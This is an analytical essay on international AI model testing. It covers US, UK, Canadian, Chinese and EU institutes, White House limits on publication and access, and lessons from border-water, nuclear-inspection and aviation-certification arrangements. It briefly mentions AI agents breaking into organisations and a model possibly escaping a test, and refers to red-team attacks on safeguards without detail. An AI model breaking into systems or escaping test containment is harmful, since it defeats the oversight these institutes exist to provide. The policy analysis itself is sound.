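The US dialogue with Britain might have led to tests, while the one with China led to statements, because Britain is an American ally and China is a rival. Having a clear task, independent testers and enough money might explain the difference just as well.

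### What to look for

The terms mandate, independence and resources are so vague that anyone can find them in a dialogue that succeeded. Each needs an indicator that an outsider could check before knowing the dialogue's outcome.

The main signs of what a dialogue's mandate will deliver are who leads the work and whether the written task names a test or only promises to "exchange views". The 2024 memorandum between the United States and the United Kingdom named a test on a public model.

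An institute's independence shows in who can stop a test or keep its results secret. A ministry nearly always has the formal power to overrule its own institute, so cases in which a ministry has used that power are more informative than organisation charts.

Resources are money, technical staff, computing power and access to models, but it makes more sense to treat access separately and ask who grants it. Nobody can test an unreleased model without access, so counting it as a resource makes the claim that well-resourced partners do more testing true almost by definition.

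The table applies these signs to four cases, mainly using the governments' own statements and agreements.

| | US-UK, 2024 | UK-Canada, 2024 and 2026 | US-China, 2024 | US-China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political lead | Technology and commerce secretaries | Ministers | White House and State Department; several Chinese ministries | Treasury secretary; Chinese vice-premier |
| Who was to do the work | The two institutes | The two institutes | The delegations | Not announced |
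| Test named in the task | Yes | No, but "exploring" them since 2026 | No | No |
| Who could stop a test or its publication | Either government or the developer | Either government or the developer | No test to stop | No test to stop |
| Testing staff | Both institutes | British; the Canadian institute was not yet running in 2024 | No team named | No team named |
| Computing power | Each institute's own | Britain offered to share in 2024 | None offered | None offered |
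| Access to unreleased models | Both institutes, from developers | British institute; Canadian unclear | None shared | None shared |
| Tests published by the pair | Two | None named | None | None |

None of the four announced a shared budget, so joint funding can't explain why only one pair published tests. The American and British institutes relied on their existing resources.

### Money and staff

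The three institutes differ a lot in size, though the available figures are not equally good.

| | UK AISI | American institute | Canadian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million | About C$10 million |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | Unclear | Unclear |
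| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with major developers | Voluntary, with five | Unclear |

The British budget comes from the Greek news site Reporter.gr, which also reports that the government allocated £240 million to the institute in 2025. The American budget comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, so the two press figures roughly agree. The Canadian figure is one-fifth of the C$50 million that the government promised in 2024 to spend over five years, and it may be out of date.

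The British institute grew quickly. When its chair arrived in June 2023, the ministry employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and its website now lists over 100 technical staff.

The progress report also shows that by early March 2024, some weeks before the memorandum with the United States, the institute had tested a leading model ahead of its release. Britain therefore already had access and testers before the memorandum. At most, the memorandum gave two institutes that were already able to test models, or soon would be, a reason to do it together.

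More funding doesn't seem to bring more access either. The American institute has slightly more money than the Canadian one and far less than the British one. It still has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other parts of the government can join the tests. Unlike the British institute, it is under the same government as the companies.

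Money affects what an institute can do with a model more than whether it gets access to one. In 2025, British testers could spend months attacking OpenAI's safeguards, which would be difficult for a small team that has to cover five developers.

### Two new names in 2025

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, but the governments gave different reasons.

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced in February at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that the government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse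 with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's scientists. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

He was mostly right about testing. The institute's 2024 reports on Claude and o1 had already covered biology, hacking and software. The institute also already had close ties with the security services, since the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had sat on its advisory board in 2024.

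The American change came in June and was more political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI became the industry's main contact in the government and took on protecting American companies and tracking how the United States compared with its competitors. It also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new priorities. But its core work, testing models for dangerous abilities, stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware.

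The new mandates did not end cooperation, although a task centred on American companies leaves less obvious room for a foreign partner. Both institutes were working with OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025, after both name changes, and NIST described the work as a partnership with the British. The form of cooperation may have changed, because the two institutes have published no joint report since the one on o1 in December 2024. But the American administration also changed in January 2025, so it is hard to attribute this to the mandates in particular.

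Neither institute has firm legal protection. UK AISI is a directorate of a ministry, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026, although some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it. A minister or president can rename either institute, change its task or replace its director without asking the legislature. The White House did much of this to CAISI in 2026.

### Who decides about testing in Washington?

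In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware links his removal to his earlier work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of CAISI, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

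The institute also lost control of what it published. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop issuing public assessments of models while the government put Trump's new executive order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, attributes this to unnamed people, who also said the White House had made the institute take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The institute continued to test models internally.

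The pause was long. In September the government still had not released the testing framework it had finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November the institute was still not publishing, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in the same article fear that officials will alter or mute the institute's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right, because a unit near the president may well have a larger budget and publish less.

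The ban matters for bilateral work even if every test goes ahead. The American institute contributed half of each 2024 report. As long as the White House stops the institute from publishing, Britain can release its own half, but the two can't publish joint results as they did for Claude. Joint tests may also have taken place in secret, in which case the lack of published results would be better evidence about the institute's independence than about its cooperation with Britain.

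By November at least five bodies had a part in American decisions about testing or about foreign partners.

| Body | Role in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements, without publishing |
| National Security Agency | Sets a classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models cross it |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Reportedly asked companies to make British testers wait |
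| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy and advises the president |
| Treasury | Leads the dialogue with China |

On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) notes that the order kept the government's existing definition of AI, so the new term did not restrict work to more powerful systems.

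The Super Intelligence Force could do more for the incident channel with China than the dialogue itself. Trump announced the Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and said it would report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to write a report on standards for advanced models and other topics. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that it may examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Paul Triolo named such reporting as a precondition for the channel.

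The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the National Security Agency's role because the agency's director both writes the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, should check the evaluations. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early. The proposal is mainly about American infrastructure companies, but public criteria would also help an ally, because UK AISI currently can't tell whether it qualifies or what it would have to change to qualify.

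### Who could test for China?

China has a legal power over unreleased models that the American and British institutes lack. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register before offering the public an AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs this system. But the checks mostly cover banned content, and the rules don't apply to models that a company keeps for its own use.

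The regulator would therefore be an awkward partner for CAISI. It could order Chinese companies to cooperate, but an American official who agreed to share test methods with it would be accused of helping a censor.

Other Chinese bodies do work that is closer to CAISI's. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks for AI models. Shanghai AI Lab, which has government backing, runs evaluations for extreme risks. Neither is known to have the power to delay a release. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions, including these two, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a network rather than an agency, and its main purpose so far seems to be representing China abroad.

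In both countries, most of the people who know how to test for dangerous abilities can't decide what happens to a model. China's internet regulator and industry ministry, the parent bodies of two possible testing partners, both sent officials to Geneva in 2024. No public account suggests that anyone there discussed a test.

### Ministers, diplomats and testers

Politicians led all four cases in some sense. Ministers also signed the memorandum between the United States and Britain, but they then handed the work to institutes whose staff worked only on AI safety. Those staff could debate jailbreaks and scoring without having to settle trade disputes first.

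The delegations in Geneva had no such body to pass the work to, and no work to continue when they got home. Diplomats can start technical work, as the American and Soviet foreign ministers did in 1987 when they agreed on a joint experiment and left scientists and technicians to carry it out.

A finance ministry has some advantages over diplomats. Scott Bessent speaks for the president on trade, can offer China things it wants, and got an incident channel into the September agreement within days of proposing it. He also has some familiarity with testing, since according to the Hindustan Times he pushed the government to give security a larger part in how it evaluates models.

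The disadvantage is that Bessent's other work interferes with the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that his Treasury helped draft November's chip restrictions. China was therefore supposed to discuss AI safety with a department that had just helped restrict its access to AI chips. A testing institute couldn't have prevented the restrictions, but while ministers argued about them, its staff could have kept working on a shared procedure.

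Some Chinese experts also want working teams to put the leaders' understandings into practice. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University called for this after the Shenzhen meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), though he was talking about the relationship as a whole. Neither government has said who would be on a team for AI.

An institute can't replace politicians. It can't authorise itself to share a sensitive method with China, and it can't warn Beijing about an attack on a power grid. Technical leadership seems to help only after someone senior has given permission.

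### Do allies simply cooperate and rivals not?

The sceptical view is that a dialogue's mandate, testers and funding all depend on the relationship between the two governments. Allies let their institutes work together because they trust each other, while rivals lack that trust and send ministers to deliver complaints. On this view, if CAISI led talks with China, it would only deliver the complaints in place of ministers.

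This view fits three of the four cases. The exception is Britain and Canada, which are close allies but have no published test of their own. The factors explain this case better, because the 2024 agreement named no test and Canada had no working institute at the time.

Other pairs also fit the sceptical view badly. An alliance is not enough to produce testing, since the United States dropped out of the international network's joint exercises in 2025 while still allied with Britain, Japan and Australia. South Korea and Singapore have no defence treaty with each other, but their institutes ran the most closely shared test.

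It might still be necessary. No pair of rivals has tested an AI model together, and the 1988 American-Soviet experiment is only a partial counterexample because those two governments had treaties that depended on the result. The United States and China have no AI treaty that depends on a measurement.

Mandate, independence and resources may reflect what governments already want from a dialogue rather than determine what it delivers. Governments that want a test will write one into the agreement and assign people who can run it, while those that only want to be seen talking will write "exchange views". If so, a better-worded mandate would achieve nothing unless the governments also changed their minds.

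One way around this is to look for changes unrelated to the foreign partner. The White House apparently removed Burns because of his ties to Anthropic, a dispute in which Britain had no part. If joint work had declined in the following weeks and recovered under a new director, that would be decent evidence that leadership matters by itself. But the ban on publication came less than two months later, so nobody outside the two governments can see whether this happened.

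### The same pair, two years apart

Comparing a pair with itself avoids some of these difficulties, because the alliance stays the same.

| | Autumn 2024 | September 2026 | Mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British technical staff | More than 30 in May | Over 100 | Over 100 |
| Basis of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
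| American request to make Britain wait | None known | Reported | Reportedly withdrawn |
| Early access to OpenAI and Anthropic models | Yes | Astra, but not Mythos 5.1 | Promised again |

Britain's position had worsened by September 2026, most likely because of the reported American request. Its skill had increased and its alliance was unchanged, so neither can explain the decline.

The October case is even more useful as evidence because British expertise and funding can't have changed much in three weeks. According to the press, the US government's position did change. Political permission therefore seems to work separately from the other factors, and its absence seems to override them.

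This comparison is also limited because the models of 2026 were far better at hacking than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AI agents had broken into several organisations that summer, and a different president was in office. Any American government might have wanted to see such models first, even with a fully independent institute in charge. The need for permission may have directly caused the change in access, but the models' abilities may be why permission became necessary.

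Permission doesn't produce joint testing by itself, either. Britain had access throughout 2025 and the two institutes published no joint report.

Between 2024 and 2026, the American lead in talks with China passed from White House and State Department officials to a cabinet member, and the result improved from two separate statements to a promised incident channel. Rivalry can't explain the improvement, because the two countries were rivals in both years. More senior leadership might explain it, as might the summer's break-ins, which gave both governments a reason to want a channel. Neither government put a testing institute in charge in either year, and no test took place.

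### How far four cases go

If mandate, independence and resources are each treated as yes-or-no factors, and the partners are either allies or not, there are 16 possible combinations. The four cases here cover about three of them, because the two rounds of US-China talks look much the same on every factor except who led them.

Four cases are far too few to estimate how much each factor matters, but a single counterexample is enough to reject some simple claims. Britain and Canada show that two allies with institutes may still not publish a test. The access dispute shows that money and skill don't guarantee early access to a model. None of the cases shows that a good mandate would have led the United States and China to test anything.

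There is no case of two rival countries putting their institutes in charge of their dialogue. This would happen if, for example, Washington and Beijing told CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab in writing to calibrate their tests on the same three public models and exchange the scores by 30 June 2027.

If the scores were delivered on time, rivalry alone could no longer explain the lack of testing so far. A sceptic could fairly reply that the two governments must have become more willing. But the exercise would still show that these two countries can do the work, which has not yet been shown.

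A failure might teach more if somebody recorded how it happened. If the two teams agreed on a procedure in March and a minister cancelled the exchange in May, the obstacle would be political permission, as it was for Britain. If the teams had full permission but still couldn't agree on what to measure, better leadership would not have helped much. If CAISI gave the Chinese testers its scores but the White House kept them secret, as it has with the institute's other results since June, those testers would know more about the exercise than the American public would.

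## Which arrangements protect the weaker partner?

The White House reportedly asked American companies to make British testers wait. This broke no agreement, because Britain had none that guaranteed access. Three long-standing arrangements between other unequal pairs of governments have firmer terms, though each has gone wrong at least once. The United States and Canada have had a joint commission for their border waters since the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors have checked each other's nuclear sites since the early 1990s, and European and American regulators rely on each other's work when they certify aircraft.

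### Five kinds of dependence

Almost every testing institute depends on others. This dependence becomes subordination when a partner can withdraw what it provides and the institute can't replace it in time. If Britain stopped sharing Inspect, its free testing software, an institute that uses it would still have a working copy. But an institute that tests a model on a company's computers loses access to the model once the company closes its account.

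| What the weaker partner depends on | What the stronger partner can do | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Delay or prevent a test | The reported American request about British testers |
| Test design | Decide what counts as harm and how to score it | Kenya's tasks, scored by Singapore's rules |
| Equipment | Decide whether and when a test runs | The same tasks, run on Singapore's platform |
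| Money | Let the work lapse | Britain's 2024 offer of computing power to Canada, missing from the 2026 renewal |
| Consent to publish | Keep an awkward result secret | The confidentiality rule between Australia and Canada |

Only the first example is known to have caused a serious dispute. Singapore had good reasons to run Kenya's tasks, and there is no sign that Australia or Canada has suppressed anything. But each arrangement would let the stronger partner stop or steer the work if relations worsened.

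Access is the hardest of the five to replace. A rich country can buy computers and hire staff, but it can't produce a leading AI model whenever it needs one to test. Dependence on the other side's test design is easier to miss than a lack of access, because the tests still take place and both countries' names appear on the report.

### Three commissioners each

Canada has about one-eighth of the population of the United States, but each country appoints three of the six members of the International Joint Commission. Under the 1909 treaty that created the commission, each country pays its own commissioners, and the two governments split the joint costs equally. Decisions need a majority, so at least one commissioner from each country has to agree. If the vote is three to three, each country's commissioners report separately to their own government, and the governments try to settle the matter.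 Either country can end the treaty with twelve months' notice.

The commission has two main jobs. Dams and similar structures that would change the natural water level on the other side of the border generally need its approval. It also studies problems the governments refer to it and makes recommendations, which they are free to ignore.

The commission has worked better than its even number of members might suggest, splitting along national lines in only a few of more than a hundred cases. One likely reason is that the commissioners rely on technical boards with members from both countries, so engineers agree on the facts before the commissioners discuss what to do.

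The arrangement helped Canada in the 1970s, when the United States was building the Garrison Diversion, a large irrigation scheme in North Dakota. The scheme would have moved water from the Missouri basin into rivers that flow to Manitoba, and might have carried foreign fish and diseases with it. In 1977 the commission recommended against building the parts that affected Canada until someone had dealt with that risk, and Congress later cut the scheme back.

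It did much less for Canada over Devils Lake, also in North Dakota. The lake was flooding nearby land, and the state wanted to drain some of the water into a river system that flows into Manitoba. In 2004 Canada asked the United States to join it in referring the plan to the commission. The United States declined, and North Dakota opened a drainage outlet the following year. Canada had turned down an American proposal for a referral in 2002, saying it was too soon.

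The Boundary Waters Treaty allows either the United States or Canada to refer a problem to the International Joint Commission alone, but by custom they do it together. This custom has protected Canada from scrutiny. Pollution from coal mines in British Columbia flows into Montana and Idaho. American officials and Indigenous nations pressed for a referral for about a decade before both governments agreed to one in 2024.

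Canada had the same number of commissioners in all these cases, so the number doesn't explain the different outcomes. What happens when the two sides disagree matters more. A tied vote stops a dam that needs the commission's approval, but the builder can go ahead if the commission can only advise or never receives the case. North Dakota could go ahead with its outlet because the treaty doesn't generally require approval for work upstream on a river that crosses the border.

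In AI, the country that hosts the developers is upstream. Two clauses for an agreement between Ardia, the invented country with the leading AI developers, and Belmor, its smaller ally, show how much depends on the default:

- Belmor's institute may test a model if both governments agree.
- Belmor's institute may test a model unless both governments agree that it should not.

Both clauses give the two governments equal votes, but the first lets Ardia stop every test by saying no, while the second doesn't let it stop any test alone. Belmor would therefore gain very little from equal votes under the first clause.

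### Inspectors from the other country

Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and each distrusted the other's nuclear programme. On 18 July 1991 their foreign ministers signed a treaty in Guadalajara, Mexico. Each country agreed to use its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and not to make, test or acquire nuclear weapons, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. The treaty's text appears in *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international body that inspects nuclear sites.

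The treaty also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its inspectors compare each nuclear site's records with the material physically there. If a plant took in 1,000 kilograms of uranium and shipped out 900, they should find about 100 on the premises, and any discrepancy larger than the error of their instruments needs an explanation.

Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency, ABACC. According to an article on latin-america.jp, their inspectors have carried out more than 2,500 inspections, and ABACC publishes the results in annual reports. The two countries pay equal shares of the agency's budget, and its top post alternates every year between an Argentine and a Brazilian.

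A participant recalls in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* that the founders first planned a simpler system, in which each country's nuclear energy commission would inspect the other country directly. Under the final arrangement, the inspectors work for a shared agency. This probably made the system sturdier, because a government angry with its neighbour could not just tell its own commission to stop cooperating or to withhold the results.

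In January 1991, Argentina and Brazil exchanged lists of their nuclear material and facilities and began a kind of improvised inspection, six months before their ministers signed a treaty in Guadalajara. Governments that spend years negotiating the terms of AI testing could likewise start improvised tests on a public model before they agree on those terms.

The two countries also brought in the IAEA as an outside inspector. In December 1991 they signed a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which the IAEA published as *Agreement of 13 December 1991 between the Republic of Argentina* (1994). The IAEA inspects the same sites and draws its own conclusions, which makes it much harder for the two neighbours to overlook something if doing so would suit them both.

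ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Brazil and Argentina, has not settled every argument about access. In 2004 Brazil and the IAEA spent months disputing how much inspectors could see of the centrifuges at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant. Brazil had put up panels to hide the machines and protect its technology. They eventually agreed on a procedure that let inspectors follow the uranium without seeing all of the equipment. Critics also complain that Brazil and Argentina have long refused the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would give its inspectors wider access, and have pointed to ABACC as a reason they don't need it. So an arrangement that protects two partners from each other can also help both of them resist outside inspection.

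The bigger difficulty in applying ABACC to AI is that it depends on reciprocity. Argentina and Brazil both had plants to inspect, so each could refuse the other's inspectors if its own were turned away. If Ardia shuts out Belmor's testers, Belmor has no leading models to withhold. Ardia and Corvia, rivals that both have strong AI companies, could copy the arrangement much more easily than Ardia and Belmor, which are allies.

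### Relying on the other regulator

The European Union and the United States signed an aviation safety agreement in 2008 that took effect in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certifies aircraft designed by American manufacturers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates the certificate, accepting much of the FAA's work and concentrating on new or unusual features. The roles are reversed for European aircraft. A joint board oversees the agreement and decides by consensus. Each side keeps the right to set its own level of safety and to act at once if it sees a danger.

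This is the closest of the three arrangements to mutual recognition, and it saves both regulators a lot of work. Its worst failure was the Boeing 737 MAX, which both regulators approved in 2017. The aircraft's MCAS software could automatically push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

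The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An international panel reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. EASA had relied on a regulator that was relying on the manufacturer, so there had been fewer independent checks than there appeared to be.

Suppose, for illustration, that one regulator's review catches 80% of serious flaws, and that a second, fully independent review would also catch 80%. Together they would miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second regulator instead accepts the first one's results, they miss 20%. Real reviews are never fully independent, since two teams tend to overlook some of the same flaws, so a second review would catch fewer additional flaws than this example suggests. But an institute that agrees to mutual recognition still gives up that second review.

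EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then set its own conditions for letting the aircraft fly again:

- EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating the decision to the FAA.
- It would complete a broader review of the aircraft's design, going beyond MCAS.
- Investigators would have to understand the two crashes well enough.
- Pilots would need adequate training.

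EASA's own pilots test-flew the modified Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service on 18 November, and EASA did so 70 days later, on 27 January 2021. EASA added some requirements beyond the FAA's, including a temporary ban on one kind of high-precision landing approach. It also got Boeing to commit to another source of data on the angle of the nose. Since then, it has examined later Boeing designs, such as the 777X, more closely than it would have before the crashes.

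The agreement survived, and EASA did not have to leave it or ask the FAA's permission to stop relying on the FAA for one aircraft. It also had the engineers to do the work and a legal power that Boeing could not ignore, because airlines can't operate an aircraft in the EU without European approval.

Europe was hardly a weak partner, since American regulators have to approve every Airbus sold in the United States. But the right to stop relying on a partner is still worth copying, because the case for it doesn't depend on distrusting that partner. The FAA may have made its mistakes in good faith, and other regulators can do a second review without settling that question.

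### Seven rules for testing AI

The table sets out seven rules that would address the five kinds of dependence.

| Rule | Dependence it addresses | Older example | Tried in AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and rotating chairs | Test design | Joint Commission (equal numbers); ABACC (rotation) | Equal chairs in the Canada-Italy advisory group, which does not test models |
| A right to run one's own tests | Test design, equipment | EASA's review of the 737 MAX | In practice by the US and UK in 2024; the EU has a legal right |
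| A right to publish separately | Consent to publish | Separate reports after a tied vote | In practice in 2024, without a written right |
| Simultaneous access | Access | None of the three | In practice in 2024, through agreements with companies |
| Secure funding | Money, equipment | Equal shares in ABACC | Governments fund their own institutes; no shared budget known |
| Notice before access is withdrawn | Access | Twelve months in the 1909 treaty | No known example |
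| More than one partner or supplier | Access, equipment | The IAEA alongside ABACC | Yes, by Britain and others |

The American and British institutes followed three of these rules in 2024 without having to write them down. That worked while both governments wanted it to. The rules would matter most when one government no longer wants it to work, as apparently happened in September 2026.

#### Rules about access

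Simultaneous access would probably help Britain most, and it would put little burden on the United States. In the earlier example, it would have given Belmor its full 42 days without shortening Ardia's review.

A notice period would protect tests that had already begun. It should last at least as long as a full test, so at least 42 days for Belmor. If Belmor's institute got a model on 1 March and Ardia decided on 10 March to end its access, the institute could keep working until 21 April and would finish its test on 11 April. Notice wouldn't preserve the institute's access to the next model, but it would give ministers six weeks to negotiate before access ended, a warning that Anthropic's foreign customers didn't get in June 2026.

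The notice requirement would need an exception for emergencies. If thieves broke into Belmor's institute and might be copying the model, Ardia could hardly be expected to wait six weeks. The exception could allow an immediate suspension of, say, seven days, with written reasons, after which the ordinary notice period would apply. Without a time limit, Ardia could avoid the notice period by calling any suspension an emergency.

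Having several suppliers helps less if they all answer to the same government. Suppose there is a 20% chance in any year that a given developer refuses to let Belmor test its models. If three developers decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If Ardia's government decides for all of them, the chance is still 20%. Britain's situation is in between, because its suppliers are all American but the reported request left out Google.

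Models with published weights are a more dependable second source and would keep an institute's staff in practice, but they cannot replace early access to the leading closed models.

#### Rules about the tests and the results

Sharing the chair equally is the most visible of the seven rules and probably the least valuable on its own. A chair can put a subject on the agenda and keep it there. But it matters little who chaired the meeting if the weaker partner's staff then run only the stronger partner's tests, on the stronger partner's computers. Rotation is still useful, because the partner that writes the first draft of a plan every year tends to get its way on the details.

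A written right to run its own tests protects the weaker partner only if its testers can choose the tasks, use their own software and see complete records of the model's attempts. If a developer or partner hands over only the final score, the weaker partner is relying on someone else's test. The gaps between South Korea's and Singapore's scores show why the choice of software matters.

Publication needs more care because a full account of a jailbreak helps the next attacker. Belmor and Ardia could agree that either may publish after giving the other 30 days to request the removal of dangerous details, such as a working attack. Neither could ask the other to soften its conclusions or keep the report secret. Each institute's agreements with developers would need the same terms. Otherwise, a company could forbid publication that the two governments had allowed.

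Funding is the protection that a weaker partner can best arrange at home. Britain pays for its own institute, so no foreign government could close it by cancelling a grant. Multi-year funding would give more protection than an annual budget, because testers need to know months ahead whether they will still have jobs. A partner with a small budget of its own is better off than one that depends on the other country for half of a larger shared budget.

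### A legal right to evaluate

All seven rules rely on the stronger government keeping its word and on companies cooperating. The European Union has instead given itself the legal power to test models that companies sell in Europe.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict a model or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

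Article 92 of the Act gives the office the power to evaluate when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate a serious risk that could affect the EU as a whole. The office must first consult a board of member states. It may talk to the company about its internal testing before demanding access, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

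A further regulation settles the practical details, including how companies must provide access, how the Commission selects experts and how it protects confidential information. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under an earlier draft, evaluators could be given internal access, source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as being able to send questions to a model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. On paper, such access goes well beyond anything in the British memoranda.

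#### What the Commission has done with it

By early December 2026 the Commission had asked many questions but had not publicly announced a single evaluation under Article 92.

The European Commission sent its first requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents companies of the kind that received the requests. The requests covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission sent a separate set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

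The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the office sent the two companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies had reported serious incidents, as they must, but that she still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

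An open letter from researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about their own tests. This is a fair request, although four months is not long for a new regulator. The Commission may be asking questions to establish that its information is "insufficient", which would justify an evaluation.

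The European Commission is preparing to test AI models itself. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model evaluation, and in September it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations, in which outside testers work inside a company. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in the leading developers' offices.

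#### How Europe got Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos, a powerful American model, in September 2026, apparently by negotiating for it. Anthropic had proposed the access in late May, but months of argument followed over its type and extent, and White House limits on foreign users complicated matters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with the company. The access did not cover Mythos 5.1.

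OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*. The article presents ENISA's tests as an application of the AI Act, but Bloomberg reports no legal demand, and ENISA is a different body from the AI Office. The Act might have made Anthropic more cooperative, since access came five weeks after the Act's powers began. But the American limits had also eased by then, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

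In September, then, the EU had a legal right to evaluate models and Britain did not, yet neither could test Mythos 5.1.

#### Where the right stops

The most important gap for testing before release is that the Act mainly applies to models on the European market and generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Lawyers have argued that the summer's break-ins fall outside the Act for this reason, because they happened during companies' internal tests. A Commission official disagrees and says the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Nobody has tested either argument in court.

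Even if the official is right, a company could avoid an Article 92 evaluation by keeping a model out of Europe, at least until the model caused harm there. The Commission might have had a way around this with Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 is on sale in Europe, the Commission could demand access to that underlying model with fewer safeguards. A lawsuit over this demand would probably not be resolved before the next model came out.

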